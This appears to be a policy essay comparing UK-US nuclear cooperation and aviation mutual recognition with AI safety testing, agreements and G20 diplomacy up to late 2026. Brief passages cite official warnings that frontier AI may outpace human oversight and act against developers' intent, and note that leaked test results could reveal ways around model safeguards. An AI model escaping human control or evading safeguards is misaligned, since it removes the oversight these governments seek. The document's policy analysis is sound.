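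### A British bomb and a bargain over uranium

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, supposedly told his colleagues, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Historians often use the remark to show that Britain wanted the bomb for national prestige, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Michael Perrin, a former official, recalled the quotation on television in 1982, and the formal minutes record Bevin's views in milder language. Brown places the remark at the January meeting, while *Why British nuclear flopped* dates it to a bad-tempered committee meeting in October 1946.

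Ministers had other reasons. The Soviet Union looked threatening, NATO did not yet exist, and Britain had no American promise of nuclear protection. Some also expected nuclear research to help industry recover. But Britain could hardly afford the project, and the economic ministers were absent when their colleagues approved it. Bevin also argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. His argument combined prestige with a fear of abandonment, both of which favoured approving the project.

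Britain still had uranium that the United States needed. Under an interim arrangement made in July 1946, it was receiving half of the ore from the Belgian Congo, and its stocks were growing while the American programme ran short. On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed a modus vivendi, or working arrangement. The United States got all of the Congo's ore for two years and could draw on British stocks if it needed more. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, and so ended Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and some reactor designs.

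The United States received ore, and Britain received a promise of information within the limits of American law. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked. Even so, the deal shows that the McMahon Act did not end all cooperation. The two countries continued to share knowledge about safety and a common adversary, but not weapons designs.

In talks after the Soviet test, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. Fuchs confessed to spying in early 1950, and Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer". In 1951 Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected to Moscow. These scandals gave American opponents of sharing a strong argument for years, although the two countries seem to have continued most of their intelligence cooperation on Soviet tests.

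Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later, the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb. In 1954, Winston Churchill's cabinet decided that Britain would build hydrogen bombs too. He argued that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power, and British military chiefs wanted a say in how the United States used its hydrogen bombs.

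### Why cooperation returned in 1958

The order of events matters for deciding what changed American policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1957 | Harold Macmillan becomes prime minister after the Suez crisis, which had badly damaged relations with Washington |
| May and June 1957 | Britain holds three large nuclear tests in the Pacific and describes them as being in the megaton range |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
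| 25 October 1957 | President Eisenhower and Macmillan issue a declaration in which Eisenhower promises to ask Congress to change the law |
| 8 November 1957 | Britain holds a fourth test, much larger than the earlier ones |
| 28 April 1958 | Britain tests another hydrogen bomb |
| 2 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the amended law |
| 3 July 1958 | The two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement |

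One explanation is that Britain regained access to American weapons data by building its own weapons. The amended law, as published on the American government's GovInfo site, supports this. It allows the exchange of weapons data only with a country that has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and Britain was the only ally that qualified.

But Britain had possessed an atomic bomb for almost six years by then, so having one was not enough. A working British hydrogen bomb cannot explain Eisenhower's promise either, because the promise probably came first. In 1992, Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books) that none of the four tests in 1957 involved a true hydrogen bomb and that Britain had bluffed its way into the partnership. Later evidence has weakened part of their case. Two of the devices tested that spring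 were thermonuclear but had disappointing yields of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and the November test was a real hydrogen bomb of about 1.8 megatons. Some Americans were not fooled anyway. Herbert York, who directed an American weapons laboratory and watched the first test, judged from the fireball that the yield was less than half a megaton.

British expertise mattered more once talks had started. Soon after the October declaration, British scientists presented their designs to an American team in Albuquerque, with an American general present to make sure his own side gave nothing away. The Americans were polite about the devices Britain had tested, but according to Dombey and Grove, they were impressed by an untested design that used the same basic principle as the American hydrogen bomb in an original form. Because the United States could learn from Britain, exchanging information was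 more attractive than simply giving it away.

Sputnik best explains the timing. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles might soon reach American cities, and within three weeks Eisenhower had promised to seek a new law. A press report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quoted the New York Times as writing that the administration had decided to fight for the change with the satellite's "indirect assistance". Sputnik does not explain why Britain benefited and other allies did not. Relations had also begun to improve before the launch. The US Air Force had decided in 1956 to share some of its targeting plans, and talks resumed early in 1957 after a break over Suez.

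Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower, took advantage of the Sputnik launch by writing to him shortly afterwards to ask whether the two countries should pool their efforts. Churchill had an even stronger claim on Eisenhower's affection, but their friendship had brought Britain few practical benefits, partly because Lewis Strauss, the president's adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to share. Scientists, military officers and officials in both countries also helped. They had stayed in touch since the war and wanted closer cooperation.

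The change in the law was necessary, but it also needs explaining. Eisenhower had considered the original restrictions unreasonable for years, but he could not lift them without Congress. Congress loosened them in 1954, and the two governments signed a limited agreement in 1955, but weapons designs remained off limits. Even in June 1958, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the amendments as satisfactory but not quite what the administration had wanted.

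The most convincing account combines these explanations. Britain's capability made it eligible, Sputnik made sharing urgent, Macmillan acted quickly, and Congress set the limits of the new arrangement. With only one case, historians cannot say whether Congress would have acted without Sputnik, or whether Sputnik would have been enough without the British tests.

Macmillan's pursuit of American secrets also affected how he handled a reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, in October 1957. His diary indicates that he played down the danger, both to the Americans and to the British public, because full disclosure might alarm Congress and ruin the negotiations. A testing institute that depends on another country's goodwill could be similarly tempted to play down a finding that embarrasses one of that country's companies.

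Even the final treaty left Washington with a lot of control. The UK and US governments' *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958), usually known as the Mutual Defence Agreement, let each side withhold anything it considered an unreasonable risk to its security. Neither could pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission. The United States would sell Britain a reactor for a nuclear submarine, but neither country could transfer complete weapons. Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy* (1958) records that Macmillan told Parliament American law still prevented such transfers. Either government could end the exchange of information after ten years with a year's notice.

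The Americans nevertheless soon shared details of nine warheads with Britain. Dombey and Grove point out that Britain had wanted a hydrogen bomb to influence American policy, but ended up giving Washington considerable influence over British policy. According to *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), cooperation has gone through good and bad periods since 1958, and in 2024 the governments were amending the agreement so that it would no longer need renewal every ten years.

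Britain and the United States remained commercial rivals throughout. *Stalking Horses* describes the United States as both a source of knowledge for Britain's civil nuclear engineers and their competitor from 1946 to 1956. In May 1957, American officials wanted to learn about Britain's Calder Hall reactor, and the British insisted that American companies pay royalties. Such disputes did not prevent the agreement on weapons a year later, partly because the negotiators mostly kept the two subjects separate.

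### The McMahon comparison in 2026

The Economist compared the restrictions of June 2026 with the McMahon Act in *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026). The American government had barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, with no exception for Britain or other close intelligence partners. The article also considered American controls on encryption from the 1970s to the 1990s, but suggested that nuclear technology might be a better analogy because AI is much more powerful than encryption and the United States has a clear lead. It noted that nuclear cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build its own bomb.

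The two cases are alike in one important respect, which is that the United States cut off an ally that had been helping it and made little effort to distinguish that ally from everyone else. But the 1946 break lasted twelve years. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the 2026 ban in less than three weeks. Presidents could not simply drop the McMahon Act because Congress had written it, whereas officials imposed the 2026 ban and lifted it by letter. An ally can recover quickly from that kind of decision but has little protection against the next one. In October, The Straits Times reported another reversal, this time over British testing.

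Britain's remedy of 1947 would also be harder to repeat, because Britain had a large supply of uranium and scientists who had worked on the American project. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Economist, doubts that an administration that withholds a model would sell an ally enough advanced chips to train an equivalent one. However, the McMahon Act kept foreigners out of a government programme, whereas American AI companies employ many of them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the magazine that the ban was untenable in the long term because companies could not continue their research without these employees.

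In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticises the general comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which would cause harm within the hour, whereas the heads of AI companies release products to the public and the harm comes later, when some users misuse them. Gibbons finds the analogy useful mainly as a warning about giving a few individuals so much responsibility. The contrast is a strong objection to treating AI as a weapon that governments keep in storage, but it applies less to the narrower McMahon comparison, which concerns how a powerful country treats an ally when it controls something the ally wants.

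### How rivals accept each other's airliners

Boeing and Airbus compete for almost every large order, and their home governments fought for years over subsidies to them. Yet the American and European regulators rely on much of each other's safety work. Under this arrangement, called mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's approval without repeating all the checks behind it.

An aircraft manufacturer first asks its home regulator to approve a new design. The two agree which rules apply, and the company then shows through calculations and ground and flight tests that the aircraft meets them. If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which covers the design rather than a single aircraft. Before a foreign airline can fly the aircraft under its own country's registration, that country's regulator must normally validate the certificate. The foreign regulator concentrates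 on new or unusual features and on points where its own rules differ, and accepts the home regulator's findings on most of the rest. After the aircraft enters service, the home regulator orders repairs and passes on warnings about defects.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires each member to accept the airworthiness certificate that another member gives to an aircraft on its own register, provided that the certificate was issued under requirements that meet international minimum standards. More detailed agreements build on it, such as one between the United States and the EU that took effect in 2011, and specify how much of each other's work regulators should accept.

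Self-interest keeps the system going. Airbus needs American approval as much as Boeing needs European approval, so a regulator that invented safety objections to help its own manufacturer would invite retaliation. Duplicating every test would also be slow and expensive for both companies. But recognition is always conditional, and every country keeps the right to ban an aircraft from its own airspace.

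### Concorde in New York

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together from 1962, was a prestige project as well as a commercial one. *When Missions Fail* (2023) presents Concorde and British nuclear power as failed attempts by the British state to secure a leading place in the world's technological future. The United States planned its own supersonic airliner until Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Concorde's commercial prospects depended heavily on flights to New York.

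In February 1976 William Coleman, the American transportation secretary, allowed British Airways and Air France to fly Concorde to Washington and New York for a 16-month trial. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy airport, banned the plane in March and said the authority needed to study the noise. Flights to Washington began in May, but the New York ban continued, and the airlines went to court.

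Concorde was louder on take-off than ordinary jets, and people who lived near the airport protested vigorously. But many in Britain and France suspected that Americans were protecting their own aircraft industry and airlines. The evidence for this is mixed. The federal government had approved the flights, and a local body that answered to local politicians had blocked them. No American manufacturer had a supersonic rival to sell, although American airlines stood to lose some of their richest passengers. The British and French governments also had a strong reason to play down the noise, since they had spent enormous sums on the aircraft.

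The judges decided the case without having to determine anyone's motives. Kennedy airport had a take-off noise limit of 112 perceived noise decibels, which Concorde could meet by following a special procedure. In September 1977 a federal appeals court held that the Port Authority could not keep Concorde out while it delayed setting a new limit, because Concorde met the one it had applied to all other aircraft for nearly twenty years. The Supreme Court refused to postpone the flights, and passenger service began on 22 November.

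The same test could help with AI. Allies have less reason to suspect a commercial motive when a government publishes in advance what makes a model too dangerous to share, and applies the rule to domestic and foreign users alike, than when it writes the rule after seeing which company or country would benefit. A weakness of the test is that a new technology may pose a danger the old rule did not anticipate. Concorde's noise included more low-frequency vibration than the existing limit took into account, so the Port Authority had some reason to request further study, though the length of the delay counted against it.

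### The Boeing 737 MAX

The second strain concerned airworthiness. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software Boeing had added repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had then accepted that approval under mutual recognition, which spread the American mistake abroad.

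China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had found no reason to act. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March and the United States that afternoon. Some of these governments stood to gain from Boeing's troubles. China was developing its own airliner and was in a trade dispute with Washington, and Europe had Airbus. But Singapore and Australia built no airliners, and investigators later confirmed that the fault was serious. Rivalry may have made some regulators more willing to distrust the FAA, but it does not explain why so many grounded the aircraft.

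Foreign regulators then stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the repairs. Experts from nine other authorities joined American officials in a review, which concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to judge it independently. EASA carried out its own design review and test flights. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Canada and EASA followed in January 2021, and China approved the revised design in December 2021. EASA also asked Boeing to work on an additional way of checking the sensor readings.

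Mutual recognition survived. Regulators still validate each other's certificates, though with more checking, and nobody proposed that every country should start from scratch. The episode also shows that apparent duplication can be useful. If the other authorities had all lacked their own engineers, they would have had to wait for the FAA. By the same reasoning, AISI is more useful to both the United States and Britain if it runs its own tests instead of endorsing CAISI's.

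### What carries over to AI

AI is more like aviation than like nuclear weapons in one respect, because private companies build the product. Roosevelt and Churchill could exchange bomb secrets because their governments owned them, but their successors would need the developer's consent, or a new law, to share a frontier model. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company to check its own work, and AI testers depend on developers for information even more than the FAA depended on Boeing.

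AI models are much easier to copy than bombs or airliners. Fuchs gave Moscow valuable designs, but Soviet engineers still needed plutonium and years of industrial work. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. This makes secrecy more important for AI than the nuclear comparison suggests. But AISI does not normally hold the weights, so a leak from its testers would more likely reveal a model's weaknesses, or ways around its safeguards, than the model itself.

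AI models also go out of date faster than aircraft or nuclear weapons. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and airlines still fly later versions of it. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and it was still a modern aircraft when the grounding ended. A frontier model would be out of date long before a review of that length was finished. Britain could wait twelve years for nuclear cooperation to resume, at great expense, because the basic weapon changed slowly enough for Britain to catch up. With AI, even a few months' delay can make a pre-deployment test pointless. Mutual recognition might therefore work better if it applied to a developer's security and testing procedures, which last longer than any one model.

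The largest obstacle is the lack of an agreed safety standard. Aviation regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can check their methods against decades of accident records. No comparable figure exists for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. AISI and CAISI could agree on exactly what a model did in a test and still disagree about whether the developer should release it, so they could recognise each other's test results well before each other's judgements about release.

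Finally, aviation regulators have power over each other's companies. In 2019, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority closed British airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX without needing the agreement of Boeing or the US government. AISI cannot stop a company from selling a model in Britain, and British companies make few frontier models for the United States to approve in return. A British law that made testing a condition of sale would give Britain some of this power, but developers might respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere.

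## What governments have signed and said

AISI has no legal powers of its own, so it depends on agreements with other governments and with developers. The official texts are good evidence of what governments wanted people to think they were doing when they signed. They are weaker evidence of motives and cannot prove that anyone kept the promises. Omissions are also evidence, because officials drafting a joint text usually remove anything one side refuses to accept.

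### The memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then American commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. Their institutes would develop a common approach to tests and share what they learned about the capabilities and risks of advanced models. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes also intended to run at least one joint test and explore exchanging staff.

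The joint test would use a publicly accessible model, so no developer had to open an unreleased system and neither government had to trust the other with one. The promises in the announcement were all about knowledge sharing. It did not promise access to unreleased models, and it set no budget or deadline.

The ministers had practical reasons to sign only a statement of intent. They could not promise models that private companies owned, Raimondo could not commit new American money without Congress, and a treaty would have needed the Senate's consent. A statement of intent could take effect immediately, which suited a quickly changing technology, but the arrangement then depended on whoever was in office. Donelan left the government in July 2024, when her party lost an election, and Raimondo left with the Biden administration in January 2025.

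Raimondo said that the partnership would speed up work "across the full spectrum of risks", both to national security and to society more broadly. By mid-2025, both institutes had narrowed their work and no longer covered that full range. Neither government announced that it was leaving the memorandum. Such a loose text can outlast a large change of policy, so its survival is weak evidence that the two governments still agree.

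Both ministers also praised the "special relationship" between their countries. Washington gave up almost nothing by using the phrase. The memorandum gave Britain visible proof that the leading AI power treated it as an equal in at least one part of the field. The two governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries, which made their agreement look like the model for later ones.

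### Canada, Norway and a defence deal

Britain signed further AI agreements in the autumn of 2026, including a renewal on 13 October of its May 2024 partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for compatible security standards, which would help each country recognise good practice in the other. Of the agreements, this comes closest to mutual recognition in aviation, although the two governments have yet to write the standards. They will also share more information, sending sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and test methods.

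Britain and Canada have promised to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, as American and British ministers did for staff exchanges in 2024. The cautious wording is understandable because exchanges raise awkward questions about security clearance and pay, but it commits the governments to very little.

Britain's agreement with Norway, signed in Oslo on 12 November, is much broader. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries will look for ways to host each other's public computing work and adopt each other's chips. Their defence bodies will consider developing and testing military AI together. AISI and its partner AI Norway will share what they know about testing and about the dangers of advanced systems. The ministers also plan to discuss industrial policy, international rules and the overlap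 between AI and other technologies, such as robotics.

| Agreement | Legal force | Money | Safety terms | Growth terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | Statement of intent, not binding | None announced | Common approach to testing, shared information, at least one joint test on a public model | None announced |
| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | No legal duties announced | None announced | Compatible standards, sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, regular exchanges between institutes | None of its own, but it builds on a separate growth partnership of 2025 |
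| UK–Norway statement, November 2026 | Expressly creates no rights or obligations | Depends on available resources | Shared testing practice and knowledge of risks | Computing, chips, research and industrial policy |

Safety is one of six subjects in the Norwegian agreement, and on the British side the ministry for business and trade coordinates all of them. This arrangement could make the cooperation more durable, because more officials and companies would lose something if it ended. It could also turn AISI's expertise into something to bargain with, and discourage its staff from criticising a partner while their own ministry is negotiating with it over data centres. It is too early to tell which effect will be stronger.

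Alliance theory predicts that a weaker ally will look for other partners when it fears abandonment. The timing fits, since Britain signed agreements with Canada and Norway within two months of the White House's request about British testers. But the Canadian agreement renewed an old one, and the Norwegian agreement grew out of a partnership that Starmer had agreed in 2024, so officials may have planned both anyway. Britain is adding to its relationship with the United States rather than leaving it. Neither Canada nor Norway could replace the United States, because neither builds frontier models, and the Five Eyes channels also include Washington.

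Britain was meanwhile drawing closer to the United States on military AI. On 22 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* that Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, would announce a new defence AI deal as he prepared to meet President Trump in New York. The announcement, which came in the same month as the White House's request, gave Burnham a success to take into their first meeting.

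These two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a military partner adds to American strength and may buy American products, whereas a safety tester looks for faults in those products. The United States can welcome Britain as a military partner and still hesitate to accept it as a safety tester, so the number of signed agreements is a poor guide to how much it trusts AISI.

Official texts can also make cooperation look weaker than it is. None of these agreements guarantees AISI access to unreleased American models, yet AISI has tested many through its own arrangements with developers. Governments that share intelligence may also have secret understandings. Officials may therefore be cooperating in ways that the public agreements don't mention.

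### Summits and their hosts

A summit host chooses the name, the guests and much of the agenda, so summits are useful evidence of what each government wants to be recognized for. Britain called its November 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. Later hosts left "safety" out of the title. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit.

Sunak wanted to make Britain the place where governments dealt with the dangers of frontier models, and he held the meeting at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not oblige the signatories to do anything in particular, but governments at the summit also backed an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer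 scientist Yoshua Bengio, and other countries agreed to host further meetings.

The American government both supported the summit and competed with it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before it opened. On the first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a separate speech on AI at the American embassy in London, where she announced the American institute. She argued that governments should consider "the full spectrum" of risks, including harms people were already suffering, while Sunak had focused on the most extreme dangers. She joined the summit on its second day. The two governments worked together throughout, and their joint announcement of a memorandum five months later included the American definition of safety. In it, Raimondo used Harris's phrase to describe the agreement.

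South Korea hosted the next summit jointly with Britain in May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted the agenda to include innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and wanted his country to count among the leading AI powers. The leaders of the United States, nine partner countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. China signed neither the declaration nor a wider statement by ministers. The group that signed the declaration was smaller than Bletchley's but went further, agreeing to build a network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

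Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, also promised in Seoul to publish the level of danger at which they would refuse to develop or release a model they could not make safe enough. This is the closest the summits have come to mutual restraint. But the promises came from companies rather than governments, each company could set its own limit, and no government undertook to punish a company that ignored its limit.

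France and India chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could still compete. He announced plans for €109 billion of investment in French AI and promoted the country's nuclear electricity as a source of power for data centres. About sixty countries and international organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

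The two governments gave different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*), and he complained that European rules burdened American companies. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

British officials denied following Washington and said they did not know the American reasons. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Kyle renamed AISI three days later, which is consistent with the official explanation.

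There is reason to doubt this, however, because the Bletchley Declaration, much of which Britain wrote, had also offered little practical clarity. Starmer was also trying to protect British exporters from Trump's tariffs, which gave him an obvious reason to join the United States in refusing. The renaming fits this explanation just as well. The public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

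India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its government wanted wider access to AI for poorer countries, more investment in India and recognition of India as a leader of the developing world. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The United States had not changed its view of what such declarations should do, however. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, an agreement that the United States valued more than the declaration.

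The United States hosted the G20 ministers' meeting in September 2026, which was separate from this series. Lutnick and Kratsios held it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials and company heads presented the United States as a model for other countries and contrasted its light regulation with the EU's. The speakers included the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Palantir.

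On 2 September the ministers agreed a joint statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six themes:

- policies that favour innovation
- technology for opportunity and prosperity
- technical skills
- intellectual property
- standards
- industrial investment and supply chains

Safety is not among them. The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to fund research, help companies sell the results and promote the use of technologies that people trust. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), the principles favour existing rules for each industry, with new regulation only where a technology raises new issues. Kratsios said countries could apply them within any legal system. This approach protects national sovereignty because each government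 decides what its companies must do.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), Neil Bradley, the lobby group's policy chief, praised the G20 ministerial meeting's attention to growth and described the private sector as the engine of that growth. His approval shows that the meeting suited industry, but not that business wrote the agenda, because the administration already preferred light regulation.

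Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed, though they had arrived with different aims. Canada had signalled it would argue for public trust and safety alongside innovation. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese vice-minister of commerce told the meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for setting AI standards. Britain also joined the consensus. Ministers could all accept the text despite their different views because it covered research, skills and investment and did not make them choose between their plans for governing AI.

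### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. In November 2027 Burnham will host the leaders in Manchester, where he wants them to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September, Andy Burnham told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and its expertise at AISI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, adds that he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. A day after Burnham and Trump met, Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported Burnham's view that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about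 AI.

Burnham's speech to business leaders and diplomats in London on 16 November is the clearest evidence that prestige matters to him. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at the Lord Mayor's Banquet*, described the G20 presidency as a chance to showcase British innovation, regain lost goodwill and tell the world that "the Britain it once knew is back". He wanted other countries to see Britain once more as "an honest broker and coalition builder". He argued that acting on British values earns goodwill, which then helps Britain to secure its interests, so by his own account he was seeking prestige partly for the influence it brings.

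Burnham's tone became more urgent at the end of November. On 29 November AISI's directors sent him a letter about the automation of AI research, and he had it published the next day. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that nobody knows how to make a model behave consistently as its developers intend. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). To show how far automation had gone, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

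The letter deserves weight as expert advice from people who have tested many frontier models, even though it was also useful to Burnham, who needed a public argument for his compact. It also shows how much British warnings depend on foreign companies, since only OpenAI could have supplied the figure about its own agents.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause serious harm. A cyber-attack had hit Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he saw evidence of AI's involvement. The attack gave him a domestic reason to act, apart from any wish to lead abroad.

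The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
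4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that criminals and other hostile users cannot get hold of it.

The guardrail on openness would extend knowledge sharing from governments to companies. The one on independent checks would require some form of model access, which no earlier agreement between Britain and the United States had promised. The one on human control could lead to mutual restraint if governments agreed to stop a developer that could not demonstrate such control. But Burnham has not proposed a limit on development or a rule for delaying releases, and almost any government could accept the four guardrails while disagreeing about what they require.

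Most of the compact's immediate burden would fall on American and Chinese developers and little on British industry, although Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is a partial exception. A government with several frontier companies of its own might have written the same guardrails, but it would have faced more resistance at home. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before announcing the guardrails, and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

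Britain has no law of its own on frontier models and does not yet require the independent checks that Burnham is asking other countries to accept in this international deal. His announcement of 30 November included a cybersecurity bill for essential services, a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. It did not include a power for AISI to demand a model from a developer.

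There is a reasonable argument for this order. Developers might respond to a British law by delaying releases there, while a shared rule would leave them nowhere easier to go. Washington might also treat a British law as a burden on American companies and retaliate. But a country that has already passed a law has a definite rule to offer others and can show that it works. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain will have spent a year without gaining any new power over developers, who will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

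### Honest broker or status seeker?

Britain has some qualifications as a broker. AISI's technical reputation means British officials can explain a risk from their own tests. Britain also persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration in 2023, before relations over AI became harder. It has less to lose from common rules than a country with several frontier companies, so its proposals could be easier to trust. As G20 president, it can keep AI on the agenda all year and give officials time to work on details before leaders meet. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other countries, which gives them a practical reason to take part.

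Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to lead the G20. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, Brown brought leaders to London. They agreed large loans for struggling economies and set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The board cannot compel governments to act, but it influences their rules. In 2026 its chair told G20 finance ministers that cyber-attacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. A body without legal force can be useful, but Washington has asked the G20 not to create bodies of this kind for AI.

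But Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. London was one of the world's main financial centres, so British rules affected foreign banks. The crisis had already cost every G20 country a great deal of money, and the American government wanted a joint response. Burnham is asking governments to act before most of them have suffered comparable harm from AI, and the companies he wants to control are mostly American.

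Britain is not neutral. It shares intelligence with Washington, has just agreed a defence AI deal and wants American investment, including through the Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025. Chinese officials could reasonably see it as being on America's side and differing only in tone. But if Burnham opposed the United States to prove his independence, he might endanger AISI's access to American models, which its reputation depends on.

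Some British politicians seem attracted by the status of hosting. Alencar (2026), in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*, reports that Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, suggested Britain as the home of a global agency to prevent reckless development. Burnham named his compact after a British city before other governments had agreed what should be in it. His interest in AI is also recent. He admits he initially needed persuading to give it its own cabinet minister, and according to Enikos, colleagues who knew more about technology mocked his surprise at how fast the issue had grown. None of this makes the proposal wrong, and it is sensible for a politician to change his mind after hearing from experts. A better test will be whether the government accepts a stronger agreement from another forum, even one named after Geneva or Delhi, as it would if it cared mainly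 about safety.

The timetable is a problem whatever Burnham's motives are. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes how much Burnham's position had changed in four months and suggests that his plans could change again before the Manchester summit. Trump's position may change as well. He has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "hoax" but acknowledged some of its risks, and in October his administration dropped its request about British testers.

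American officials disagree about AI policy, so Britain has no single US position to accept or oppose. Curi describes a contest for control of the policy between Lutnick's Commerce Department, which holds most of the legal powers, and Kratsios's office in the White House. The rivalry was visible in North Carolina, where several of Kratsios's guests appeared by video and Lutnick then pointed out that his own had come in person. While the administration was urging other countries not to create regulators, it was discussing an AI body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate their own industry under government supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any such body. The administration had also finished an unpublished framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. American officials may therefore accept some of the checks that Burnham wants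 but reject an international body to carry them out.

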